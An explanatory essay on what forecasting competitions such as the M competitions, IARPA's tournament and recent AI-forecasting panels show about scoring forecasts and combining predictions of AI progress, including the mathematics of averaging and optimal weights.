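# What forecasting competitions teach about combining predictions of AI progress

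## What is a forecasting competition, and what does it measure?

In a forecasting competition, many people or methods predict the same quantities, and the organisers score every prediction against what happened. Researchers have run such competitions since the early 1980s, first on numerical records such as sales and economic output, later on political events, and in the past few years on the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). Experts, trend lines and detailed models often give different forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Someone who needs a single forecast has to decide whether to average them, which to trust more, and whether to adjust the result by judgment. Competitions offer the best evidence on those choices, though most of it comes from subjects far removed from AI.

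In every competition, the organisers fix a set of questions and state in advance what observation will settle each one. Entrants submit their forecasts before they can know the outcomes. A scoring rule, also fixed in advance, turns each pair of forecast and outcome into a number. Each entry also has to beat a baseline forecast, which comes from a simple reference method such as "no change from the last known value". (Competition organisers usually call it a benchmark, but AI researchers use that word for a standard test for scoring AI systems.) Without a baseline, the scores mean little. For example, an average error of 3% is unimpressive if the quantity hardly ever moves by more than 2%.

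When a competition uses numerical records, organisers can hold back the latest data and ask entrants to forecast it. Entrants who know the dates, however, can look up what happened. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021), a review of seventeen competitions, therefore advises organisers to leave the dates out in such cases. The alternative is a live competition, in which entrants forecast events that have not happened yet. The outcomes cannot leak, but organisers must wait for them before scoring the forecasts. The exercises on AI described below are all live.

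### From 1974 to the M competition

In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared forecasting methods on 106 time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as monthly sales. They invited no other forecasters, so this was not yet a competition. *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, by the statistician Rob Hyndman, quotes some of the reactions when they presented the work to the Royal Statistical Society. Several discussants assumed that each series obeyed some true model and that the forecaster's job was to find it, which left little point in combining forecasts, as Newbold and Granger had done with success. Maurice Priestley argued that combining could help only if the model behind the Box-Jenkins forecast was inadequate. In the Box-Jenkins approach, an analyst inspects each series and fits a model to it from a family known as ARIMA, which predicts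 from past values and past errors. Gwilym Jenkins, one of its inventors, insisted that "model building is best done by the human brain".

Five years later, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented a comparison of a larger set of methods to the same society. *Accuracy of Forecasting* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1979) tested the methods on 111 series and found that simple ones were more accurate than ARIMA models (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020). In a discussion that turned personal, Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that Box-Jenkins, "if properly applied", could do worse than so many simple methods, and suggested that the analysts' skill was to blame. Makridakis and Hibon told Priestley that "empirical evidence is in disagreement with his theoretical arguments".

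Chatfield had a point, because when one team runs every method, nobody can separate the quality of a method from the skill of the person using it. Makridakis's next study addressed this by having specialists run the methods they knew. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported this study, which became known as the M competition and tested 24 methods on up to 1,001 series. It also had a longer forecasting horizon and more measures of accuracy than the earlier study, and the organisers offered the data and programs on computer tape to anyone who wrote in. Box-Jenkins took its expert more than an hour per series, so the organisers let him work on a sample of 111.

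Accounts differ on how open the competition was. Hyndman calls it the first true forecasting competition and writes that anyone could submit forecasts. The 2021 review by Makridakis and colleagues describes seven participants, all known to the organiser, who invited them by telephone or ordinary mail. The review is probably the better guide to who took part, because the organiser co-wrote it. The competition largely confirmed the 1979 finding that complex methods do not necessarily beat simple ones, and it changed what forecasting researchers regarded as evidence.

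### Points, probabilities and distributions

Competitions can ask entrants for different kinds of forecast. A point forecast is a single number for an unknown quantity, such as 4,200 units for next month's sales. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event that may or may not happen. A distribution forecast spreads probability over all the values a quantity might take. Forecasters usually express it as a few quantiles, values below which the outcome will fall with a stated probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked AI experts for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. Treated as one forecast, these medians imply a one in four chance that the share will exceed 28%.

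Each form of forecast needs its own scoring. For point forecasts, the percentage error is the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome, so forecasting 110 when the answer is 100 is an error of 10%. The scaled error is the gap divided by the average error that a simple baseline made on the same series' past, so a value below 1 means the forecast missed by less than the baseline did on average. Percentage errors are easier to understand, but they become very large when the outcome is near zero. Makridakis and his colleagues had to leave a few series out of some of their 1982 averages because the percentage errors exceeded 1,000%.

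For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event fails to happen, the same forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. Somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some authors add the squared differences for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles all these figures.)

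The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The score she expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report q doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero when q equals p, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 if she says 70% and only 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does better by overstating her confidence. Organisers who used it would collect exaggerated forecasts, and averaging them would not recover what people thought.

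The formula also shows why Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. The unavoidable part, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a probability of 99%, so a mediocre forecaster on easy questions can get a better score than an excellent one on hard questions.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Forecasters get better Brier scores if they are calibrated and also move away from the average when they have reason to.

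### The M competitions

Makridakis and various colleagues repeated the 1982 exercise on a growing scale. M3, published in 2000, used 3,003 series from business, demography, finance and economics. M4, in 2018, used 100,000 series and included prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain the outcome with a set probability) as well as point forecasts. M5, in 2020, ran on the data science website Kaggle with $100,000 in prizes and drew 8,229 participants from 101 countries. Nobody can consider each series individually at these sizes, so nearly all entries are statistical forecasts, which a fixed rule computes from the data. M2, in 1993, also included judgmental forecasts, which a person makes or adjusts by opinion.

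Most of the M competitions mix time series from many fields, which helps show what works in general. M5 covered only sales at ten American stores of one retailer, and according to the 2021 review, its findings may not hold for a Chinese grocer in the same year, or even for another American grocer five years later. AI capabilities differ from M5's data much more than either grocer's sales would.

### Probability tournaments

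Political events rarely have a long numerical record, so forecasting them relies on human judgment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for a book published in 2005, but he promised them anonymity and held no formal contest. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a formal contest called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE).

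*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the design from the perspective of one of the competing teams. Each of five research programmes recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers. The intelligence community wrote the questions, more than 200 by then, on matters such as the price of Brent crude oil or a clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. IARPA scored each programme by its Brier score accumulated over time, so teams did better if they reached the right answer early. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It had also randomly assigned its forecasters to work alone or in teams, and with or without training, to measure the effect of each arrangement. Each year it put its most accurate 2% into elite groups and called them superforecasters. The word now also refers to other people with top records in forecasting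 tournaments.

Forecasting competitions get their rigor as much from their questions as from their scoring. Tetlock and his colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, and that a pundit who was wrong can always say the event nearly occurred or will occur later. Competitions avoid both problems by asking for a numerical probability that an event will happen by a set deadline.

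### Panels and surveys on AI

Three exercises have applied these methods to AI, and each differs from a pure competition in some way. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and domain experts, with the experts chosen for their knowledge of a subject rather than their forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy, because they wanted to see whether people with opposed views could change each other's minds. Only 38 of the 172 questions had an answer by mid-2025, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. The institute compared the forecasts on those questions with two baselines,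 "no change" and trend extrapolation, which assumes the past rate of change will continue. Many of the remaining questions can't be scored for decades because they concern the distant future.

The AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers on AI, ran a survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior, and half of them expected machines that outdo people at every task by 2030. They forecast scores on five AI benchmarks, the revenues of AI companies and a few other matters. Every question was optional, and respondents gave a median and, if they wished, an 80% interval. A leaderboard ranked the respondents, and the organisers combined the whole set of forecasts, called a pool,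 by taking the median of everyone's medians.

The survey also showed how hard it is to keep conditions equal for all forecasters. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best reported score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 24%. People who answered in early December therefore started from a much lower best score than people who answered in January. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the organisers gave 35% as the current record without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

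The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, is the most careful of the three. It asks its panel five or six questions a month. Over the first three rounds, the panel consisted of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The researchers show respondents past data for each question, pay them to take part, and award prizes based on proper scoring rules. They also compared the experts who took part with those they had invited. Of those who took part, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to match the invitation list did not meaningfully change the results.

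Some LEAP questions have no outside measure to settle them. In the spring 2026 round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. A forecaster can get this right by predicting her colleagues' opinions, regardless of what AI systems can do.

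### Winning and being accurate

The top-ranked entrant in a competition may not be the best forecaster, partly because of chance. Suppose each event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. On a single question, the worse forecaster wins 30% of the time, whenever the event doesn't happen. Over 38 independent questions, as many as the XPT had resolved by mid-2025, the worse forecaster still finishes ahead about 23% of the time. Over 200 questions, about the size of ACE in 2014, this happens roughly 5% of the time. For this reason, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) begins by building a system that writes and resolves large numbers of questions for testing AI forecasters. Size is also a strength of the big M competitions, where a run of lucky guesses cannot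 win across 100,000 series.

Those percentages assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI in a single year are not, because scores on several benchmarks tend to rise together when models improve quickly. Someone who expected a fast year will do well on most of the questions if the year is fast, so the leaderboard will in effect have tested one guess many times. When all the forecasters make the same wrong guess, they have a shared error, which averaging their forecasts does not remove. Whether high performance lasts is a better test of skill. The superforecasters in ACE did not slip back towards the average from one year to the next, as they would have if they had only been lucky.

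Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but a prize for first place alone can also give them a reason to misreport. Suppose 100 entrants face five independent questions and all believe 70% on each. Ninety-nine report 70%, and the last reports 95% every time. Her expected Brier score is 0.27 per question, worse than the others' 0.21. But if all five events happen, which by her own estimate has a 17% chance, she wins outright, whereas an honest entry would only have tied with the rest.

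Rankings also depend on the accuracy measure. In the 1982 M competition, changing the measure changed the order of the methods, sometimes considerably, and Makridakis and colleagues wrote that the goal was to learn how methods differ, not to look for "winners" or "losers". Comparing forecasters with a baseline is usually more informative than ranking them. A ranking of the XPT's individual forecasters would not show that, as a group, they did no better on the resolved questions than forecasts of "no change" or a continued trend.

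## Do complex methods beat simple ones, and do combinations beat both?

Elaborate forecasting methods did poorly against simple baselines for the first twenty years of the M competitions. They began to win in 2018 and won clearly in 2020, though only on certain kinds of data. Averages of several forecasts did well throughout.

### Simple methods hold their own, 1982 to 2000

The first M competition (M1) compared 15 methods and nine variations on them. According to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M1 competition*, the organisers concluded that complex methods did not necessarily beat simple ones, and that a combination of methods was more accurate, on average, than the methods that went into it. They also found that the ranking of methods depended on the measure of accuracy, and that a method's accuracy depended on how far ahead it had to forecast.

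Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) report in *Forecasting in social settings* that simple exponential smoothing had the lowest average percentage error. It forecasts with a weighted average of past values, in which the weights shrink by a fixed proportion with each step back in time. If the latest value gets a weight of 0.3, the one before it gets 0.21 and the one before that 0.147. The method gives the same forecast for every future date, so the organisers first removed the seasonal pattern from each series and put it back afterwards.

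Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos attribute the poor performance of complex models to two false assumptions. The first is that the model that best fits past data will also forecast best. A model with many parameters can fit both the pattern in a series and its random variation, which does not repeat. The second is that the pattern stays the same. When it changes, simple methods tend to lose less accuracy.

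Paul Newbold, whose 1974 study with Granger began this research, objected in 1983 that a single competition could not settle such a complex issue. Makridakis and his colleagues responded with more competitions. M2, which tested human judgment, produced much the same result about complexity. M3, published in 2000, included more methods and more participants, especially neural network researchers, and again led to similar conclusions. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*, the organisers set minimum lengths for its 3,003 series so that entrants had enough data to build accurate models, but the minimum for a yearly series was only 14 observations.

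The Theta method, a new entry, won M3. Its original description took several pages of algebra, but Hyndman and Billah (2001) showed in *Unmasking the Theta method* that it amounts to something much simpler. The standard version removes the seasonal pattern and takes the plain average of two forecasts. One extends a straight line fitted to the series. The other applies simple exponential smoothing to an altered series in which each point lies twice as far from that line.

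The algebra is short. Let X be the series, T its last date, L the fitted line, b the amount the line rises per period, and S( ) the smoothing forecast. The altered series is 2X − L. If the smoothing weights are the same throughout, the Theta forecast for h periods ahead is

½ L(T + h) + ½ S(2X − L) = S(X) + ½ [L(T + h) − S(L)].

Neither S(X) nor S(L) changes with h, and L rises by b each period, so the forecast rises by b/2 each period. Theta is therefore simple exponential smoothing plus a trend at half the slope of the fitted line. Using it means assuming that growth will continue at half its past average rate, a compromise between "no change" and full trend extrapolation.

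Theta's advantage was modest. In *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020), its average percentage error was about 2.5 points lower than that of a seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast, 1.3 points lower than that of simple exponential smoothing and 1 point lower than that of the Box-Jenkins method.

### M4: a hybrid wins, and pure machine learning fails

Machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, assume little about the shape of a series and learn the relationships in it from data. By 2018 they had transformed image and speech recognition, and many people expected them to do the same for forecasting. In March of that year Makridakis and two colleagues published a test of ten popular machine-learning methods against eight statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series from M3. The machine-learning methods were less accurate on both measures and at every forecasting horizon,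 as Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) recall in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*.

In the M4 competition, outsiders forecast 100,000 time series. The strongest baseline, Comb, was the plain average of three versions of exponential smoothing: one with no trend, one with a steady trend and one with a trend that fades. The University of Nicosia, which hosted the organisers, announced that all six pure machine-learning entries had done worse than Comb. Only one of the six beat the seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast.

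Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, and most of those averaged ordinary statistical forecasts. The winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and its error was 9.4% lower than Comb's. The runner-up, from the University of A Coruña and Monash University, was a weighted average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, and a machine-learning algorithm chose the weights. Sixteen methods beat Comb, by 4.49% on average.

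Makridakis and Petropoulos concluded that complex methods had at last proved clearly better than simple ones. Before the competition, the organisers had predicted that simple methods would be nearly as accurate as the best methods.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from complexity, because Comb was not the best simple average available. Makridakis and colleagues later ran the best available methods from M1, M3 and M4 on the data of all three competitions, and added an average of two standard automatic methods, one exponential smoothing and one ARIMA. Measured by scaled error, this average was almost as good as the M4 runner-up, and it was easier and faster to compute. Theta, the winner of M3, was less competitive on the M1 and M4 data. Only the runner-up and the two-method average, both of them combinations, did consistently well on all three datasets.

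### M5: models trained across many series

Machine-learning entries won outright in the 2020 competition, M5. Entrants forecast daily sales, 28 days ahead, of 3,049 products at ten Walmart stores. They received more than five years of sales records, along with data on prices, promotions and holidays. The organisers also scored totals by department, store, state and so on, which brought the number of series to 42,840, and they gave more weight to series with higher dollar sales.

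The best of the 24 baselines was plain exponential smoothing, fitted automatically to each product in each store, with the forecasts added up to give the totals. Of the 5,507 teams, 415 (7.5%) beat it, and only 35.8% beat a seasonal version of "no change". These shares make the task look harder than it was, because 2,939 teams submitted forecasts only in the practice phase. But even if all 415 were among the 2,568 teams that submitted final forecasts, only 16% of those teams beat exponential smoothing.

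The M5 winner's error was 22.4% lower than the baseline's, and each of the top 50 teams improved on the baseline by more than 14%. In *The M5 Accuracy competition*, the organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), call M5 the first of their competitions in which every top method was pure machine learning and significantly better than all the statistical baselines.

The winner of M5, YeonJun Im, was a South Korean undergraduate with little experience of forecasting sales. He used LightGBM, a program that builds a forecast from a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. He trained 220 models, some on all the sales of one store and others on one category or department within a store. Six of them covered each product, and his forecast was their plain average. The runner-up averaged five models per series, and the third-placed team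 averaged 43 neural networks, also with equal weights. Because the best entries were combinations of complex methods, M5 did not set complex methods against combinations.

The most important of three changes since M3 was that entrants could train one model on many series at once, which forecasters call cross-learning. Forecasters had usually fitted a separate model to each series, which gives a flexible method very little data to learn from. Suppose a store has sold a new snack for only three months. The snack's own sales record cannot show how a national holiday affects demand, but a model fitted to thousands of products can estimate the effect from similar snacks. The two best M4 entries already used cross-learning, even though the M4 series came from unrelated fields and their dates did not line up. In M5 the series covered the same days in the same stores, and essentially all of the top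 50 teams used cross-learning.

Entrants also had useful information besides past sales. When the organisers added promotions and special events to one of their exponential smoothing baselines, its accuracy improved by about 6%, and the same change improved an ARIMA baseline by 13%.

The third change was quick feedback. For most of the competition, a public leaderboard scored each team's forecasts for a hidden four-week period. The best teams also ran their own tests, usually by holding back at least the last four 28-day periods of data and forecasting them. Machine-learning methods have so many possible settings that only repeated testing can show which ones work. Even with this feedback, many teams did not pick their best submission. If every team had, 672 would have beaten the top baseline instead of 415.

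On average, the top 50 teams beat the baseline by 40% on Walmart's overall sales, by about 23% at middle levels such as departments, and by only 3% on individual products, whose daily sales are mostly noise. The results also depended on the scoring. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 and the baseline by their performance on the typical series, without the dollar weights, the winner came 13th and the runner-up 47th.

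Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, point out that every competition has had a different winner, and argue that a victory like this one will not happen again. Earlier contests on Kaggle give reason to doubt that. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, reviewed six contests held between 2014 and 2018, four on shop sales, one on visits to Wikipedia pages and one on visits to restaurants. In these too, combinations of models trained across series tended to beat models fitted to one series at a time.

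Training across series has also helped on M3's own data. Makridakis and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of four kinds of neural network on the 3,003 series and took the median of the copies' forecasts. Combinations of these networks did better than most standard methods, especially on monthly series and long horizons, but took much more computing time. The outcomes had been public for two decades, so this is weaker evidence than a win in a live competition.

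Pretrained time-series models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, take the same idea further. A developer trains one model on a very large collection of series from many fields, and a user then applies it to a new series without fitting anything. These models appeared after the M competitions described here, so those competitions cannot show how they compare with a simple average. A fair comparison needs outcomes that occurred after training ended, because the competition series and their outcomes are public and may be in the training data. The reasons for the M5 result suggest that such models should help most on a series that resembles many others in the training data.

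### M6: a live test on financial markets

The M6 competition covered financial returns, where beating a simple baseline is notoriously hard. Starting in March 2022, teams forecast the returns of 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds over twelve successive four-week periods. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would fall in each fifth of the 100, from lowest to highest. The organisers scored these forecasts with a relative of the Brier score that gives a larger penalty the further the probabilities lie from the fifth in which the asset ended up. The baseline gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, which always produces an average score of 0.16 across the 100 assets.

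*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that 38 of the 163 teams that entered at the start, or 23.3%, beat the baseline over the year. Only three teams beat it in all twelve periods. The median team scored 0.162, just worse than the baseline, and the mean score was 0.179 because some teams did very badly. Eleven teams beat the baselines for both forecasting and investing, but none of them cut its forecast error by more than 2.2%.

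The organisers averaged the forecasts of all 138 teams that had submitted something other than the baseline, and this average beat both the baseline and the typical team. Averages of only the top 5%, 10% or 15% of teams beat even the best single team, but the organisers picked those teams after seeing the final scores, which nobody can do in advance. The average of all 138 teams doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a pool can be useful even when most of its members are not, because much of their individual error cancels out.

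The organisers tested whether sophistication helped and called the result inconclusive. Among the most accurate 20% of teams, 14 described a machine-learning approach and 12 described an ordinary time-series approach.

### When complexity pays

The competitions suggest that a complex method is worth using when the forecaster has many related series to learn from and outcomes arrive quickly enough to show which version of the method works. M5 met both conditions. The M4 series were numerous but mostly unrelated, and the pure machine-learning entries failed while methods that combined statistical forecasts did well. M6 shows that the two conditions are not enough. Entrants had decades of market data and daily score updates, but the past data contained little that would predict which assets would do better than others.

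Forecasts of AI capabilities meet neither condition well. Scores on a benchmark often approach their maximum within a few years, so each record is short, and forecasters can't check a prediction about 2030 until then. They should start from an average of a few simple forecasts and ask anyone offering a more complex model to show that it would have beaten that average in the past.

The evidence for combining forecasts is stronger than the evidence for any particular method, because combining has worked on very different data. It worked in M1, where the combined methods were simple; in M4, where most were statistical; in M5, where they used machine learning; and in M6, where the forecasts came from competing teams. But in all of these contests some forecasts were too high and others too low, so the results are a poor guide to combining forecasts that share a large error.

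### Are competition data representative?

Critics of M4 said its series did not resemble the ones businesses need to forecast. The makers of the program ForecastPro, the most accurate entry on the weekly series, said many of those series differed from what they usually saw in business. Practitioners at Google wrote in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* that the competition differed from the problems they work on. The critics wanted more weekly, daily and hourly data, along with the kind of information a company would have, such as prices and how products are grouped into departments.

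M4 excluded intermittent series, which have zeros in some periods, such as the sales of a slow-moving product. In *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (2020), an earlier version of their study, Bojer and Meldgaard found that in four of the six Kaggle contests they studied, more than 98% of the series were intermittent to some degree. The series in those contests were also harder to predict than most M4 series.

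The M4 organisers accepted both complaints and designed M5 to address them, using daily sales data with many zeros, along with prices and a full hierarchy of stores and products. M5 included important kinds of data that M4 had left out, but it was narrower. It reproduced one company's situation so closely that its findings may not hold for other retailers, as Makridakis and colleagues concede.

Robert Fildes, a forecasting researcher who co-wrote the M1 study, gave a different reply. As Bojer and Meldgaard report it, he argues that competitions produce a shortlist of proven methods, none of which is best for every task. He says forecasters should choose from the list by running a small competition on their own data or by looking at how the methods did on the M4 series most like theirs.

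Later results partly supported the critics. Pure machine learning failed in M4, but within two years it was clear that this result did not hold for retail sales, and so did not hold for machine learning in general. The advantage of combining forecasts did carry over to M5 and the Kaggle contests.

The objection is stronger for AI, because none of the M competitions included records of AI performance. Fildes's advice still applies in a limited form. A forecaster can hold back the latest year of benchmark scores and check whether a trend line, a "no change" forecast, a more detailed model or an average of them would have come closest. The result deserves less confidence than a similar test on shop sales, because there are far fewer benchmarks than products in a store and benchmark scores tend to rise together.

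## Why does averaging work, and should every forecast count equally?

Averages did well throughout the M competitions because forecasters' errors partly cancel. Suppose one forecaster expects a benchmark score of 40, another expects 60, and the score turns out to be 52. The first is 12 points too low and the second 8 too high, but their average is only 2 too low. If the score had been 80, both would have been too low, and the average would have missed by 30 while the second forecaster missed by 20.

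The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance around the average. The variance is 100 in both cases, so the squared error is 104 − 100 = 4 in the first and 1,000 − 100 = 900 in the second. A simple average therefore never has a larger squared error than its members have on average, but it can still be far from the truth if they all miss in the same direction.

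### How much error averaging removes

A more general formula relates the gain to the size of the pool. Suppose each of N forecasters has an average error of b, perhaps because they all tend to guess too low. Each forecaster's error has variance s² around that average, and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r.

The error of the pooled forecast is b plus the average of the N individual variations. To find the variance of that average, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by N². There are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², so the result is

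[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²[r + (1 − r)/N].

The expected squared error is this variance plus the square of the average error:

b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/N].

If s = 1 and r = 0.5, a single forecaster has an expected squared error of 1 + b². Averaging ten forecasters reduces it to 0.55 + b², and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505 + b². The first nine additional forecasters remove 0.45, while the next ninety remove only 0.045. No number of forecasters could reduce the error below 0.5 + b², which two forecasters with uncorrelated errors would achieve.

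Adding forecasters does not change b². If b is also 1, the expected squared error is 2 for one forecaster, 1.55 for ten and 1.505 for a hundred, so averaging a hundred forecasts removes only about a quarter of the error.

Shared error enters the formula in two places. The term b covers errors in the same direction on every question, such as when a whole field underestimates progress year after year. The correlation r covers surprises that affect everyone's error on a particular question. For example, forecasters who predicted FrontierMath scores in early December 2024 all lacked the same piece of news, because OpenAI had not yet announced o3.

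Evidence from ordinary time series fits the formula. In *Averages of Forecasts* (1983), Makridakis and Robert Winkler found that as they averaged more methods, accuracy improved and the choice of methods mattered less. A pool also benefits from forecasts that go wrong for different reasons. With s = 1 and b = 0, a hundred forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 give an expected squared error of 0.802, while two forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 give 0.6. A second trend line fitted to the same benchmark scores adds much less than a forecast from people who reason differently.

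*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, notes that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters use similar methods and overlapping information.

### Optimal weights for two forecasts

If one forecaster is more accurate than another, it seems wasteful to count them equally. John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts in 1969. Call the standard deviations of the two errors σ₁ and σ₂, and their correlation r. If neither forecast is biased, the weight on the first that minimises the expected squared error is

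w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

and the second forecast gets 1 − w.

Suppose the first forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the second's 1.2, and the correlation is 0.5. The numerator is 1.44 − 0.6 = 0.84 and the denominator is 1 + 1.44 − 1.2 = 1.24, so the weights are about 0.68 and 0.32. These weights give an error variance of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for equal weights and 1 for the better forecaster alone. The plain average therefore achieves about 70% of the possible reduction in variance relative to the better forecaster, without requiring anyone to know who is better.

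In practice, the optimal weights have to be estimated from past errors, and with only a short record the estimate can be far from 0.68. A weight that misses the optimum raises the combined forecast's mean squared error by the denominator, 1.24, times the square of the miss. Equal weights always miss by 0.18, so an estimated weight beats them on average only if its typical miss is smaller than that.

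According to Elliott and Liao's *Combining Forecasts* (2025), estimating weights for m forecasts from T past outcomes raises the expected squared error by a fraction of at least (m − 1)/T. The example has two forecasts, so estimating the weights from ten past outcomes adds 10% to the 0.87 from optimal weights. The result is about 0.96, which is worse than the 0.91 from equal weights. The two approaches break even at about 22 outcomes. If the second forecaster's errors had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1.2, they would break even at about 82, because equal weights would then be nearly optimal.

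Bates and Granger also suggested a simpler scheme that ignores the correlation and weights each forecast by the inverse of its past average squared error. In the example, this gives weights of 0.59 and 0.41 and a variance of 0.88, most of the way to the optimum. These weights also vary about half as much as the optimal weights when both are estimated from the same record. With ten past outcomes, the expected variance is roughly 0.90, slightly better than with equal weights. Wang and colleagues report that Newbold and Granger's 1974 study and later work by Winkler and Makridakis found that schemes that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to use them.

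The full formula can also give a forecast a negative weight. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller error size divided by the larger, which is 0.83 in the example. If the correlation were 0.9, the weights would be 1.29 and −0.29, and forecasts of 60 and 70 would combine to about 57, below both. This is right if 0.9 is the true correlation, because the worse forecast then helps predict the better one's errors. But few people would trust a record of a dozen outcomes to justify a negative weight.

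### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights often beat estimated optimal weights in practice, even though they could never beat the true optimal weights if those were known. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after finding it in forecasts of economic growth in seven countries, but Bates and Granger had already noticed signs of it in 1969.

The standard explanation, as in the example above, is that estimating weights from a limited record introduces error. Smith and Wallis (2009) gave this explanation in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* and supported it with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. When the best weights are equal, estimating them can only add noise. Smith and Wallis also advised forecasters to ignore the correlations between forecast errors.

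Claeskens and colleagues gave the argument a general mathematical form. The usual derivation finds the best weights as if they were fixed numbers, then estimates them from data. Because the estimated weights are uncertain, the variance of the combined forecast has an extra term. In the simplest case, with two forecasts and a weight independent of them, this term is the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the forecasts. The combination can also be biased even if both forecasts are unbiased, because the weights and the forecasts often come from the same data. A combination with estimated weights may therefore do worse than equal weights, or even worse than one of the original forecasts.

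This explanation works only if the gain from optimal weights is small, since a large gain would outweigh the noise from estimating them. To see how large the gain is likely to be, Elliott and Liao generated many possible patterns of error in which all forecasters were equally accurate, their errors were positively correlated and no optimal weight was negative. In the vast majority of cases, squared error was less than 5% higher with equal weights than with optimal weights. With seven forecasters and 200 past outcomes, the error added by estimating the weights exceeded the possible gain in 90% of cases. With 100 outcomes, it did so in nearly all of them.

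*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) attributes the simple average's success partly to estimation error, but also gives other causes. Conditions change, so past accuracy is no longer a reliable guide to who will do well. Researchers usually discard poor forecasts before combining the rest, which then deserve similar weights. Studies in which the simple average does badly may also get less attention.

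Their main warning is that the simple average is less robust than its reputation suggests. In one example, the first forecast comes from the correct model and the second is the historical average. If the predictable part of the outcome varies as much as the unpredictable part, averaging the two forecasts produces 25% more squared error than using the first alone. No weighting can improve on the first forecast in this case, so the task is to identify that forecast.

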